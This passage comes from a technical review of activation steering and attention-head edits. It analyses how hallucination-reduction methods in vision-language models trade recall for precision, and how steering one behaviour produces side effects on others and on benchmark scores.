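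His experiments show that one direction can have several unrelated effects, but not how often this happens with vectors that nobody designed for the purpose. ITI gives a milder example with an averaged direction. As the direction's strength rises, LLaMA first gives more answers that are both true and informative, then increasingly replies "I have no comment".

In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla tested whether ordinary steering vectors match the concepts they are meant to represent. He analysed vectors for 950 concepts in Gemma-2-2B using sparse autoencoders, networks trained to split activations into many separate features. Across four steering methods and five layers, the matching feature was among the top 20 in at most 0.4% of cases, no better than chance. This counts against a simple match between steering vectors and concepts, but the autoencoders may have divided the concepts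 incorrectly.

### The case for approximate linearity

Hewitt accepts that steering vectors and linear probes work well and that some directions may be linear, but he objects to treating linearity as a rule developers can rely on.

Ahmad and colleagues found that most of the components they tested responded in proportion to the dose over the normal range, which supports linearity within limits. McGrath and colleagues also found that compensation was approximately linear. Both findings come from naturally occurring signals, and Ahmad and colleagues' covers only one true/false task.

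In *Plato's Key*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a simple relationship between the activations of different models. They took one model's internal state at the word "France", rotated and rescaled it, and inserted it into another model in place of that model's state at "Germany". The second model then completed "The capital of Germany is" with "Paris". Across 12 models, such transfers succeeded in a median of 41% of cases, compared with 55% when a model received its own state for "France". More flexible ways of translating between models rarely worked better.

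A rotation preserves all angles and relative distances, so the models must arrange at least some facts in similar ways. This suggests much regular structure, but it doesn't test either part of the linear hypothesis, because Cheng and colleagues replaced one complete state with another. They did not lengthen a concept's vector to strengthen it or add vectors to combine two concepts.

These findings are compatible with Hewitt's if linearity is a local approximation that is good for modest changes along directions the model uses and unreliable elsewhere. If so, a developer can't infer the effect of a strong edit from a weak one, or the combined effect of two edits from their separate effects. For example, in the vision-language model R1-Onevision, strengthening the reasoning and perception heads together raised accuracy on MathVision, although neither edit had a clear benefit on its own.

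## Loss of detail and fluency in image descriptions

A photograph shows a woman at an oven, with a sink behind her and a small bottle on the worktop. A model names all four objects and adds a microwave that isn't there. One of its five object mentions is wrong, so instance-level CHAIR is 20%. After an edit, the model leaves out the two objects it was least certain about, the microwave and the bottle. CHAIR falls to zero, although the new description adds no information. F1 falls only from 89% to 86%, while recall falls from 100% to 75%.

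Huang therefore recommends reporting caption length and the amount of correct content alongside CHAIR. The wording of the request alone can greatly change the score. In *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning*, Nguyen, Yoon and colleagues (2026) found that InstructBLIP invented objects in 3.1% of its captions when asked for a short caption and in 60.9% when asked for a detailed description.

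### The recall behind SADI's scores

Xu and colleagues report CHAIR and F1 for SADI, their median-based attention edit, but not recall. If precision $P$ equals one minus instance-level CHAIR, recall follows from the other two:

$$R = \frac{F_1\,P}{2P - F_1}$$

For the unedited LLaVA-1.5-7B, an instance-level CHAIR of 15.6% and an F1 of 76.7% imply a recall of about 70%. With SADI, a CHAIR of 4.9% and an F1 of 76.4% imply a recall of about 64%. F1 fell by only 0.3 points because the gain in precision offset most of the loss in recall. By the same calculation, recall fell from 72% to 66% for LLaVA-1.5-13B, from 68% to 62% for Shikra and from 60% to 56% for MiniGPT-4.

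For every 100 objects in the photographs, the unedited 7B model's descriptions include about 70, plus 13 that aren't there. The edited model's descriptions include 64, plus 3 that aren't there. The edit therefore removes roughly two real objects for every three invented ones. That may be a good trade for a system that files insurance photographs but a poor one for a blind user who wants to know what is on the table.

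The calculation assumes that CHAIR and F1 count the same things, but CHAIR may count every mention while F1 counts each object once. Models repeat real objects more often than invented ones, so the error rate per distinct object would then be higher than the published rate per mention. If it were 1.3 times as high for both models, recall would be 74% without the edit and 65% with it, a larger loss than the calculation gives.

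A fall of six points is also a net figure, so the edit could have removed ten real objects and added four others. Huang proposes reporting two rates for such cases, the share of wrong answers that an edit corrects and the share of correct answers that it makes wrong, because edits with the same net result can do very different amounts of damage.

### Comparison with shorter captions

The simplest way to say less is to stop early. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (2025) reports that real objects become rarer and invented ones more common as a caption goes on, so cutting off the end removes the worst part. Xu and colleagues tested several limits on caption length, and their scores make it possible to compare attention edits with plain truncation on LLaVA-1.5-7B. The recall column again comes from the formula above:

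| Captions | Token limit | CHAIR, sentence level | CHAIR, instance level | Implied recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 256 | 53.0% | 15.6% | 70% |
| Unedited | 64 | 23.8% | 8.0% | 63% |
| Unedited, beam search | 64 | 17.6% | 6.0% | 63% |
| PAI | 256 | 24.2% | 7.2% | 63% |
| Mean of all heads | 256 | 25.0% | 7.1% | 64% |
| SADI | 256 | 20.8% | 5.3% | 64% |
| SADI | 64 | 15.4% | 4.7% | 61% |

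Stopping the unedited model after 64 tokens gives nearly the same result as letting it write at length with PAI. SADI makes fewer errors than truncation at slightly higher recall, but its advantage is far smaller than the drop from 53.0% to 20.8% suggests. Truncated beam search even has a lower sentence-level score than SADI's long captions.

With both models limited to 64 tokens, SADI still lowers sentence-level CHAIR from 23.8% to 15.4%, and recall falls by only about two points. Most of the recall loss comes later in the caption. Raising the limit to 256 tokens adds about seven points of recall for the unedited model and about four for the edited one, so SADI's later sentences mention about half as many new real objects.

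### Stronger edits and the subtraction test

Xu and colleagues also varied SADI's two strength settings, one at a time. Hallucination kept falling as the edit grew stronger, but beyond a certain point F1 dropped sharply. They call this an "overcorrection cliff", attribute it to the loss of useful language knowledge, and recommend settings right at its edge. Settings this close to the drop leave little margin when a developer moves to another model, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that other architectures may need different values.

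Arithmetic alone would produce a similar pattern. While many invented objects remain, an edit that makes the model more cautious raises precision and lowers recall, so F1 stays about level. Once precision nears 100%, it can't rise enough to offset the lost recall. Moving from 95% precision and 64% recall to 100% and 50%, for example, lowers F1 from 76% to 67%. A stable F1 can therefore hide a loss of detail until most of the inventions are gone. At a strength of 0.6, the mean method removed nearly all inventions, but its scores imply that the model named only about a third of the objects present.

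The subtraction test is more revealing. SADI only adds to attention logits. Xu and colleagues tried a variant that also subtracts from the logits of suspicious background patches, with a strength $\beta$. The last two columns are calculated from their scores:

| Edit on LLaVA-1.5-7B | CHAIR, sentence level | CHAIR, instance level | F1 | Implied recall | Inventions per 100 real objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
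| None | 53.0% | 15.6% | 76.7% | 70% | 13.0 |
| Add and subtract, β = 2.0 | 41.4% | 10.9% | 78.4% | 70% | 8.6 |
| Add and subtract, β = 1.0 | 36.2% | 9.5% | 78.2% | 69% | 7.2 |
| Add and subtract, β = 0.5 | 31.6% | 7.2% | 77.8% | 67% | 5.2 |
| Add only (SADI) | 20.4% | 4.9% | 76.4% | 64% | 3.3 |

Under the heading "The Danger of Explicit Subtraction", Xu and colleagues argue that background patches provide useful context, and that without them the model relies more on language habits and writes text that is fluent but poorly grounded in the image. They cite the rising F1 as evidence of fluency, but F1 measures which objects a caption names, not how well it reads.

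The figures fit a simpler explanation, that changing $\beta$ moves the model along the trade-off between precision and recall. Subtracting from image logits undoes part of the increase in image attention, so a larger $\beta$ brings the model closer to its unedited behaviour. All three variants still hallucinate less than the unedited model and have a higher F1. With $\beta = 2$, the model invents a third fewer objects and keeps practically all its recall. For every 100 real objects, the add-only version removes about five more invented objects than $\beta = 2$ but also misses six more real ones. A user who cares equally about avoiding invented objects and mentioning real ones should therefore prefer $\beta = 2$, which the paper presents as a failure.

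Xu and colleagues say in their limitations section that lower hallucination scores don't rule out "a conservative-generation effect". They add that F1, POPE and MME can't fully distinguish better grounding from mentioning fewer things the model might get wrong.

### Recall under other attention edits

Other methods show the same pattern as SADI. *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?* (2026) compared methods for reducing hallucination and found that those that hallucinated less generally also mentioned less. The correlation between sentence-level CHAIR and recall was 0.73. On AMBER, a benchmark with its own annotated photographs, the correlation between hallucination and coverage (the equivalent of recall) was 0.70. Some contrastive decoding methods increased both hallucination and recall. CAAC, the blank-image correction, was one of two methods that reduced hallucination without losing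 recall.

Jung, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured the trade-off for PAI in *Visual Attention Never Fades*. On LLaVA-1.5, PAI raised precision from 84.7% to 90.6% but lowered recall from 79.5% to 72.4%. To find out why, they generated 3,000 captions and compared the patterns of attention over the image for every pair of the first 100 tokens. In the unedited model, the patterns changed substantially as the caption progressed. With a boost like PAI's, they became nearly static, and sinks took a larger share of the attention. Because PAI adds most to patches that already score highly, the model keeps attending to the same patches and gets less information about new objects.

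This explanation is plausible, but raising attention to the image isn't the only way to lose recall. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Attention Distribution to Information Flow for Hallucination Mitigation*, do the opposite and direct attention towards text. They estimate that by the last layers, text tokens have absorbed more than 80% of the visual information, and argue that heads should therefore read it there. Their method, SEVI, looks for heads that give more than half of their attention to text and picks out those that concentrate on a few text tokens. It then mixes the attention $W'$ of such model heads into the attention $W$ of others:

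$$\hat W = \frac{W + \omega W'}{1 + \omega}$$

In "balanced" mode, $\omega$ is 0.5 and an edited head keeps two-thirds of its own pattern. In "focused" mode, $\omega$ is 4 and it keeps one-fifth. SEVI also contrasts the word scores with those for a different image, to offset the stronger influence of language habits. The table gives the results for the unedited model, then balanced mode, then focused mode:

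| Model (token limit) | CHAIR, sentence level | CHAIR, instance level | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 (512) | 54.6% → 34.8% → 17.8% | 16.4% → 9.0% → 5.5% | 72.6% → 68.3% → 56.9% |
| LLaVA-NeXT (128) | 32.2% → 25.8% → 20.8% | 11.0% → 9.3% → 9.9% | 56.4% → 49.0% → 37.8% |
| Qwen2-VL (128) | 30.2% → 20.2% → 18.8% | 8.3% → 5.3% → 7.0% | 53.1% → 54.3% → 41.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL (128) | 28.6% → 22.2% → 16.4% | 9.3% → 7.0% → 7.1% | 56.0% → 53.9% → 39.2% |

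In focused mode, LLaVA-1.5 leaves out more than a fifth of the objects it used to name, a drop in recall that Zhao and colleagues describe as slight. In the three newer models, a slightly larger share of mentions is wrong in focused mode than in balanced mode. Focused mode's sentence-level score is lower only because the models name fewer objects. Qwen2.5-VL loses about 17 real objects per 100 while avoiding fewer than three invented ones.

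The attention edit seems to cause this loss, because the contrast with a different image, used alone, raised LLaVA-1.5's recall to 75.0%. As with SADI, the damage appears late in the caption. With a 64-token limit, balanced mode had higher recall than the unedited model (59.5% against 56.6%).

Caption length is an imperfect guide to how much content is lost. Sandhu and colleagues' complete method halved the average caption length, but recall fell only from 78% to 70%, so much of the missing text must have contained no new objects. Captions can also lose content while staying long. *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* (2026) examined versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B that developers had retrained on preferred and rejected answers. Their captions stayed long but named fewer types of object, and the original model's caption still included about half of the types they missed. Retraining can thus cause the same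 loss as editing heads, and a check on length alone would miss it.

### Edits that preserve detail

Jung and colleagues built SPARC to avoid the static attention they had found. At each step it compares the attention $a_j$ that an image token receives, averaged over the heads of one layer, with a running average $\tilde a_j$ from earlier steps:

$$r_j = \frac{a_j - \tilde a_j}{\tilde a_j}$$

If $r_j$ exceeds a threshold (1.5 for LLaVA-1.5), SPARC multiplies the token's stored value vectors by 1.1 in every layer. A patch whose attention rises from 0.2% to 0.6% scores 2 and qualifies. A sink that stays at 5% scores zero because its attention hasn't risen. The increases compound, so the value vectors of a patch that qualifies ten times are about 2.6 times as large for the rest of the caption. Because SPARC scales values and not attention logits, it doesn't directly reduce the heads' share of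 attention on text.

With SPARC, LLaVA-1.5's precision rose from 84.7% to 87.7% and its recall from 79.5% to 80.0%. The change in recall is too small to count as a clear gain, but PAI lowered recall by seven points in the same test. People who compared captions of 100 images also judged SPARC's more complete and more accurate than the unedited model's. PAI's precision was still higher than SPARC's, so SPARC reduces errors less than PAI does.

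More detailed captions can contain errors that these scores miss. In one of the paper's showcase captions, the edited model describes a cat as "wearing a blue pillow on its head" and lists a laptop among the pillows. CHAIR would not penalise either statement as such.

SEVI's balanced mode also raised recall slightly on Qwen2-VL while reducing both CHAIR scores. CAI, the shift towards captioning by Li and colleagues, made answers more informative and reduced hallucination on MMHal-Bench. That benchmark asks specific questions about an image, so the result may not extend to long descriptions.

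Training can greatly reduce a model's hallucinations with little loss of detail. Nguyen and colleagues trained InstructBLIP with an F1 score as the reward instead of CHAIR. Its sentence-level CHAIR fell from 59.1% to 17.8%, while its recall fell only from 71.3% to 70.2%. Prompts that warned the model about hallucination did much worse, with a CHAIR of 45.1% and a recall of 63.1%. The reward and the test both used COCO's object labels, which favours the trained model, but the result still suggests that reducing hallucinations doesn't have to cause a large loss of recall.

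### Repetition

An edit can also make captions longer and emptier. Zohrabi and colleagues had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 500 COCO images with and without an attention edit, using the same prompt and greedy decoding:

| Average per caption | Unedited | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 91.5 | 96.2 |
| Number of different tokens | 53.8 | 49.5 |
| Neighbouring token pairs that repeat an earlier pair | 9.4% | 15.4% |
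| Longest passage that occurs more than once, in tokens | 3.2 | 7.0 |

In the worst cases, the edited model repeated itself. The unedited model described a pan of rice, broccoli and tomatoes in a few normal sentences. The edited model began the same way and then repeated "rice pilaf with rice and" over and over. In another caption, it kept returning to street signs on top of a pole.

A caption that loops until the 512-token limit consists almost entirely of repeated pairs. If such captions alone had raised the average share of repeated pairs from 9.4% to 15.4%, they would have made up about 7% of all captions and added about 30 tokens to the average length, which rose by only five. Milder repetition must therefore have been fairly common, unless the other captions became much shorter.

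The static attention that Jung and colleagues observed could be one cause, since a model that keeps attending to the same patches may well repeat the same phrases, but nobody has tested this link. Zohrabi and colleagues don't name the edit or its strength, so the table shows that an attention edit can do this kind of damage, but not how much SADI or PAI does at its recommended setting. The effect seems milder for Yang and colleagues' edit, which lowered human ratings of quality only slightly.

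CHAIR and F1 don't measure repetition. Mentioning the same real bowl six times doesn't lower a caption's recall, and if CHAIR counts every mention, the repeats improve the caption's instance-level CHAIR score, where lower is better.

### Choosing or correcting captions from outside

Zohrabi and colleagues propose leaving the model's activations alone. They use their detector, HaloProbe, in two ways.

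In the first method, re-ranking, the model writes five candidate continuations of up to 20 tokens, HaloProbe scores them, and the model continues from the best one. The score penalises suspected inventions and also rewards objects that are probably real, with one-tenth the weight, so a candidate gets some credit for mentioning them. In the second method, correction, the model finishes its caption, HaloProbe marks the suspected inventions, and GPT-5 deletes them with as few other changes as possible.

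The last column again uses the recall formula:

| Model and method | CHAIR, sentence level | CHAIR, instance level | F1 | Implied recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, correction | 51.6% → 17.6% | 15.2% → 5.2% | 75.1% → 75.2% | 67% → 62% |
| LLaVA-1.5, re-ranking | 52.0% → 25.2% | 15.6% → 7.2% | 74.6% → 76.1% | 67% → 64% |
| Qwen3-VL, correction | 24.8% → 12.2% | 8.0% → 4.3% | 74.6% → 74.6% | 63% → 61% |
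| Qwen3-VL, re-ranking | 25.8% → 15.6% | 7.9% → 4.9% | 74.9% → 75.2% | 63% → 62% |
| InternVL3.5, correction | 31.6% → 16.6% | 8.7% → 5.1% | 74.5% → 75.7% | 63% → 63% |
| InternVL3.5, re-ranking | 34.6% → 15.0% | 9.5% → 5.2% | 73.7% → 74.0% | 62% → 61% |

Correction avoids loops because the unedited model writes the text, but it still loses detail. On LLaVA-1.5, recall falls by about five points, nearly as much as with SADI. Deleting words can't add objects the caption missed, and whenever the detector wrongly flags a real object, GPT-5 removes it. In one caption of a cake on a table, correction replaced the bowl, cup and spoon with "several other items".

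Re-ranking preserves more detail than SADI. For LLaVA-1.5, it removes about three invented objects for every real object lost, compared with one and a half for SADI, probably because a different continuation can contain other real objects in place of the invented one. But re-ranking takes more computation, which grows in proportion to the number of candidates.

Both methods have an advantage in this test. Zohrabi and colleagues trained HaloProbe with CHAIR's labels on half of a set of 5,000 COCO images, so the detector learned to find exactly the errors that CHAIR counts. The test does not measure how well it finds invented objects outside the 80 object types, such as a fence.

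### Newer models have less to gain

In the same results, the newer Qwen3-VL has a sentence-level CHAIR of 24.8% with greedy decoding and no edits, less than half of LLaVA-1.5's 51.6%. Many attention edits bring LLaVA-1.5 down to about the level of the unedited Qwen3-VL.

Part of this difference may also come from Qwen3-VL describing less of each image. Its implied recall is 63%, four points below LLaVA-1.5's, although it may use more words that CHAIR's vocabulary doesn't cover. It still invents fewer objects, between five and six per 100 real ones, compared with 12 for LLaVA-1.5. An edit that lowered Qwen3-VL's recall by six points, as SADI does on LLaVA-1.5-7B, would lose more real objects than the total number of objects the model invents.

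Results for attention edits on Qwen models are similar. On Qwen2.5-VL, SEVI's focused mode made a poor trade-off between removing invented objects and keeping real ones, and its balanced mode lost about as many real objects as it removed invented ones. Balanced mode reduced invented objects and increased real ones only on Qwen2-VL. SPARC also helped Qwen2-VL, but less than it helped older models. When GPT-4o scored captions out of 100 by comparing them with detailed human descriptions, SPARC raised the score by 1.4 points on Qwen2-VL (78.3 to 79.7) and 5.1 points on LLaVA-1.5 (56.4 to 61.5).

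### Small objects, counting and reading text

Recall counts every object equally, whether it is a spoon or a person. Models name the main subject of a photograph almost every time, so the objects that an edit removes from a description are probably small, partly hidden or at the edge of the scene. None of the recall figures above separates objects by size.

The evidence on counting and position is mildly positive. Xu and colleagues report that SADI improved LLaVA-1.5's scores on MME's existence, counting and position subtasks. But a model can correctly answer that there are two spoons when asked and still omit them from its description. There is even less evidence on how well models read text in an image when describing it. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, the caption produced with SADI includes the number 23 on a player's jersey, which the unedited model left out.

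Scores that cover attributes and relations can rise while recall falls. Zhao and colleagues used CAPTURE, which compares the objects, attributes and relations in a caption with those in reference descriptions. LLaVA-1.5 scored 52.6 without an edit, 53.7 in balanced mode and 58.0 in focused mode, which lost the most recall on COCO. The edited captions may describe the remaining objects more accurately, but CAPTURE is a weighted average of F1 scores, so a gain in precision can outweigh missing content here too.

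## Effects of steering on other abilities and behaviours

An edit can harm the task it is meant to improve, for example by making the model omit objects or repeat phrases. It can also change how the model solves arithmetic problems, how often it asks for clarification or how it treats an angry user. Most research on these wider effects uses text prompts and steering vectors in the residual stream.

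### A matrix of 67 behaviours

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measures how steering one behaviour changes many others. Its list of 67 behaviours includes empathy, the use of analogies, making minimal changes to code and detecting harmful intent. It tests the open models Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B.

For each behaviour $i$, they built a steering vector $v_i$ of length one in the usual way, from the average difference between about 50 pairs of contrasting prompts. They added it in one middle layer, at every token of the prompt and the answer:

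$$h' = h + \alpha\,\bar n\, v_i$$

Here $\bar n$ is the typical length of the stream at that layer, so $\alpha = 0.02$ means a push of 2% of that length. The vector reliably changed its target behaviour for 52 behaviours on each Gemma model and 47 on Qwen. The other behaviours were used only as possible side effects.

One cell of the matrix gives the effect of steering behaviour $i$ on behaviour $j$. Ong and colleagues computed it as follows:

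1. They found the widest range of strengths at which the text did not degenerate. The unsteered model had to find the text at most 20% more surprising than usual (measured by perplexity), and the text could not be too repetitive.
2. They picked five evenly spaced strengths in this range and generated four answers at each, for 96 prompts. The prompts covered ambiguous requests, coding, questions about a document, emotional support, creative writing and borderline-harmful requests, because a behaviour such as empathy can appear only where there is an occasion for it.
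3. A separate model, Gemma-4-31B, scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, nearly always on a scale from 1 to 4.
4. For each prompt $p$, they fitted a straight line to behaviour $j$'s scores as the strength changed. They averaged the slopes $\hat\beta_{ijp}$ over all $P$ prompts and multiplied the result by the width $w_i$ of the range:

$$M_{ij} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_p \hat\beta_{ijp}, \qquad \Delta_{ij} = w_i M_{ij}$$

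Suppose the strengths for empathy run from −0.02 to 0.02, and $j$ is the use of examples. On one prompt, the average scores at the five strengths are 2.0, 2.1, 2.2, 2.3 and 2.4, so the slope is 10 points per unit of $\alpha$. On another prompt, the score stays at 3.0, so the slope is zero. With only these two prompts, $M$ would be 5 and $\Delta$ would be $5 \times 0.04 = 0.2$ points. The whole matrix took about 128,000 generations per model.

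### How common and how large the side effects are

Between a third and a half of the tested pairs showed a statistically significant side effect:

| | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs with a side effect | 33% | 49% | 50% |
| Side effects per steered behaviour | 22 | 32 | 33 |
| Median size, in points | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Side effects larger than half a point | 7% | 23% | 22% |

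The test could typically detect effects of 0.10 to 0.12 points or more, so some of the remaining pairs may have weaker ones.

The median change of 0.20 to 0.25 points is small, and it covers the whole range from the strongest push against a behaviour to the strongest push towards it. A steered answer therefore differs from an unsteered one by at most about half that amount. The largest effects would be easy to notice. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards clear explanations of policies raised initiative (volunteering unrequested suggestions) by 1.09 points. Steering towards minimal answers lowered the use of examples by 0.92 points.

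The number of side effects also depends on the vector. On the same model, steering initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while steering the detection of harmful intent changed only nine. Random vectors changed scores by about 0.007 points even at 7.5 times the usual strength, though this check covered only six cells. So the side effects seem to come from the particular directions rather than from disturbing the model in general.

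Normalisation can explain little of the effect on the Gemma models. The largest steering vector used on them was a tenth of the residual stream's length, so normalisation would shrink everything else in the stream by about half a percent. On Qwen, the steering vectors were up to 80% of the stream's length, enough to shrink the rest by more than a fifth.

Separate halves of the prompts gave similar matrices, with rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.86. The judge's reliability is less certain. Its scores closely matched those of a second model from another family on a subset of the answers (a rank correlation of 0.93). For a human check, one of the researchers corrected ratings that a language model had drafted for 15 behaviours, without seeing the judge's scores. The resulting rankings agreed with the judge's well enough to meet the study's own standard for only four of the 15.

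### Elaboration and terseness

A single pattern explains about 64% of the variance in each matrix. Some vectors increase initiative, examples and step-by-step teaching while reducing minimal answers and punchy writing. Others do the reverse. Mathematically, the pattern assigns one number to each steered behaviour and one to each measured behaviour, and multiplies them:

$$\Delta_{ij} \approx a_i\, b_j$$

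If a vector has $a = 0.5$, initiative has $b = 1$ and minimal answers have $b = -0.8$, the vector should raise initiative by 0.5 points and lower minimal answers by 0.4 points.

The judge might be giving long answers higher scores on many behaviours. Ong and colleagues tested this by adjusting the scores for answer length, and the pattern remained. They also found that in unsteered answers, the strongest pattern among the 67 scores explained only 9% to 10% of the variance. The definitions of the behaviours therefore don't overlap enough to produce the result, and steering itself seems to make the behaviours change together.

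The 64% figure gives most weight to the largest effects. When side effects are counted individually, 43% to 50% were due more to something other than wordiness. A developer who knows that a vector makes a model wordier can expect the model to give more examples and more unrequested advice, but can't predict the vector's other effects from wordiness alone.

### Why comparing vectors is not enough

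On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness makes the model disclose uncertainty more often, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty makes it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours where steering each one significantly affected the other, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs like this. Nearly all of these pairs passed a stricter test of both effects together.

Developers sometimes try to anticipate side effects by comparing steering vectors, usually with cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. But any similarity score is symmetric:

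$$f(v_i, v_j) = f(v_j, v_i)$$

Suppose steering A raises B by 0.3 points, while steering B lowers A by 0.3. The score for the two vectors doesn't depend on their order, so any forecast based on it alone must be the same in both directions. Any nonzero forecast therefore has the wrong sign for one of the effects. The best possible forecast is the average of the two effects, which here is zero and is off by 0.3 points for each.

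In tests on behaviours left out of the fit, ordinary cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variance in side effects, and the best of several variants explained 23%. Ong and colleagues also split each matrix of effects into a symmetric part and an antisymmetric part, which no similarity score can explain. The antisymmetric part held 35% to 41% of the total squared size, so a perfect similarity score could have explained about 60%, or somewhat less if the effects of behaviours on themselves are excluded. Asymmetry is therefore only part of the reason for the low scores, and cosine similarity also misses most of what a symmetric score could capture.

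A steering vector's similarity to the refusal direction did not correlate positively with its measured effect on refusals, so low similarity doesn't show that a vector is safe. Steering for a harmless trait can weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests, as *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) also reports.

### Forecasting side effects from unsteered text

Ong and colleagues propose a forecast that treats the steered and the measured behaviour differently. It needs the steering vector and between 1,288 and 2,039 ordinary, unsteered answers with the judge's scores. From these answers they learn two things:

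- For each behaviour $j$, a linear probe $r_j$ predicts the judge's score from the residual stream, four or five layers after the point of steering.
- A matrix $W$ predicts the stream at that later layer from the stream at the steered layer.

The forecast estimates what the push will look like at the later layer and how strongly the probe would respond to it:

$$\hat M_{ij} = (W v_i) \cdot r_j$$

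The two predicted effects can have opposite signs, as a two-dimensional example shows. Let $W$ leave vectors unchanged, with steering vectors $v_A = (1, 0)$ and $v_B = (0, 1)$ and probes $r_A = (1, -0.5)$ and $r_B = (0.5, 1)$. Steering A then has a predicted effect of $v_A \cdot r_B = 0.5$ on B, while steering B has a predicted effect of $v_B \cdot r_A = -0.5$ on A. The cosine similarity of the two steering vectors is zero in both cases.

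To test the forecast on new vectors, Ong and colleagues left out one steered behaviour at a time. They checked the signs of the tenth of effects with the largest predicted size, and they also compared the predicted and measured rankings of each vector's effects:

| Model | Signs right, cosine | Signs right, forecast | Ranking, cosine | Ranking, forecast | Ranking, limit set by noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
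| Gemma-3-4B | 66% | 68% | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.83 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 75% | 78% | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67% | 71% | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.91 |

Always guessing the more common sign was right in 50% to 58% of cases, so the forecast is informative. However, it was only slightly better than cosine similarity at predicting signs, and the difference was not statistically significant for any of the models when Ong and colleagues compared the two methods on matching cells. The forecast has a clearer advantage in the rankings, but it remains far below the limit set by measurement noise.

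The forecast is also poor at finding large side effects, meaning those in the top tenth by measured size. Of the five behaviours it ranked first for each vector, 25% to 34% had a large side effect. Picking the five behaviours that other vectors change most was right 42% to 54% of the time, but this requires steering and measuring many other behaviours first. The tenth of effects that the forecast flagged contained only 18% to 23% of the large ones, though it got the sign of those right at least 90% of the time.

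The length of $W v_i$ roughly indicates how disruptive a vector will be overall. Its rank correlation with a vector's average side effect was 0.51, 0.79 and 0.65 on the three models. Part of this correlation arises because different vectors were applied at different strengths. After adjusting for strength, the correlations fell to 0.27, 0.60 and 0.56, and the first may be due to chance.

All the rankings above cover only the 37 to 46 behaviours per model that a probe could recognise reliably. When all 67 behaviours were included, the correlations for new vectors fell to between 0.22 and 0.30. The probes are probably the main weakness. Ong and colleagues steered the models, measured the change in the stream and applied the probes to that change instead of to $W v_i$. This raised the correlation on Gemma-3-12B to 0.45 but slightly lowered it on the other two models.

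The forecast assumes that a side effect grows in proportion to the strength, so it would fail for vectors like Hewitt's, which steer towards a different task at each strength. Within the tested ranges, the relationship was often curved, but only slightly. These results can't be extended to strong edits, which the ranges exclude by design.

### From steering vectors to attention heads

All of these are edits to the residual stream, so applying the results to attention heads is an inference. This inference is most plausible for Inference-Time Intervention, because its shifts to the heads of one layer add up to a fixed vector in the residual stream. A developer could use that vector in place of $v_i$, but the method edits several layers, and their effects may not simply add up.

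Edits to attention logits, such as PAI and SADI, have no fixed vector, because the change they make to the residual stream depends on the image and the text so far. A developer could average this change over many examples, but that requires running the edit, which the forecast is meant to avoid. The matrix also contains no behaviours specific to images, such as naming small objects.

### Knowledge and reasoning under steering

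Steering does almost no damage in some tests of knowledge but causes scores to collapse in others. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* reports changes typically below 5% on MMLU and TriviaQA. This is good evidence of little damage for most of its six models. However, one model scored 22.0% on MMLU before steering, below the 25% expected from guessing, so its score could hardly have shown a loss.

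Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, also report minimal loss outside the behaviour they steer. They rotate activations instead of adding a vector. Two perpendicular directions $b_1$ and $b_2$ define a plane, and the method turns the part of the activation that lies in this plane, $h_P$, to a chosen angle $\theta$:

$$h' = h_Q + \|h_P\|\,(\cos\theta\; b_1 + \sin\theta\; b_2)$$

The edit leaves the rest of the activation, $h_Q$, and the total length unchanged, so it avoids the shrinking that a long added vector causes. Vu and Nguyen checked general abilities on shortened versions of six benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems. Each version has only 100 questions, so a loss of a few points would be hard to distinguish from chance.

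How much steering harms other abilities can depend on the trait being steered. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) steered Llama-3.3-70B towards honesty and towards compassion and measured MMLU, where the unsteered model scored about 82%. One method stayed within about 3 points of that score for both traits. Another lost 4 points with compassion but 16 with honesty. The paper attributes the larger loss to ordinary tokens falling on the "not honest enough" side of the learned boundary, which caused the method to steer the model even on exam questions that needed no correction.

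An edit can also damage an ability that depends on the information it suppresses. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) steers models to judge an argument by its logical form, whether or not its content is believable. As the edit suppressed content, performance on factual questions dropped sharply, while performance on formal logic often held up better. Fluency was largely intact at steering strengths of 0.4 to 0.6 but clearly worse at 0.8 and above.

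Side effects depend on steering strength in nearly all of these studies. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) found that MMLU accuracy falls as a model is steered more strongly along a direction for "evil". *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (2026), which aimed to improve reasoning, found that mild steering improved a 1-billion-parameter Llama's results on commonsense questions and GSM8K, but the results began to worsen at the highest strength tested. A report of little damage is therefore informative only if it also gives the strength used and the size of the intended effect.

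### Multiple-choice tests and written answers

A multiple-choice score can stay the same because steering hardly affects the model during the test. A model can answer an MMLU question in one pass, after which a program compares the scores of the four options. If the developer steers only the last token, the edit changes the model's activations once per question, but at every new token when the model writes out a solution.

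Multiple-choice tests can reveal severe damage from steering, provided the edit acts on the whole question. In *Steering Under Compression*, Bhandari and Wade (2026) found that MMLU accuracy stayed flat at every strength they tried when they steered only the last token, but fell from 80% to 36% when they steered all tokens. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) reports that when its comparison methods steered all tokens on MMLU, their output degenerated into fragments of web addresses, while the paper's own method had only small side effects.

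In *Ghost Hunt*, a November 2026 post, Harabor, Ye and colleagues also warn that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss damage to a model's written answers. The knowledge tests in Inference-Time Intervention have the same weakness.

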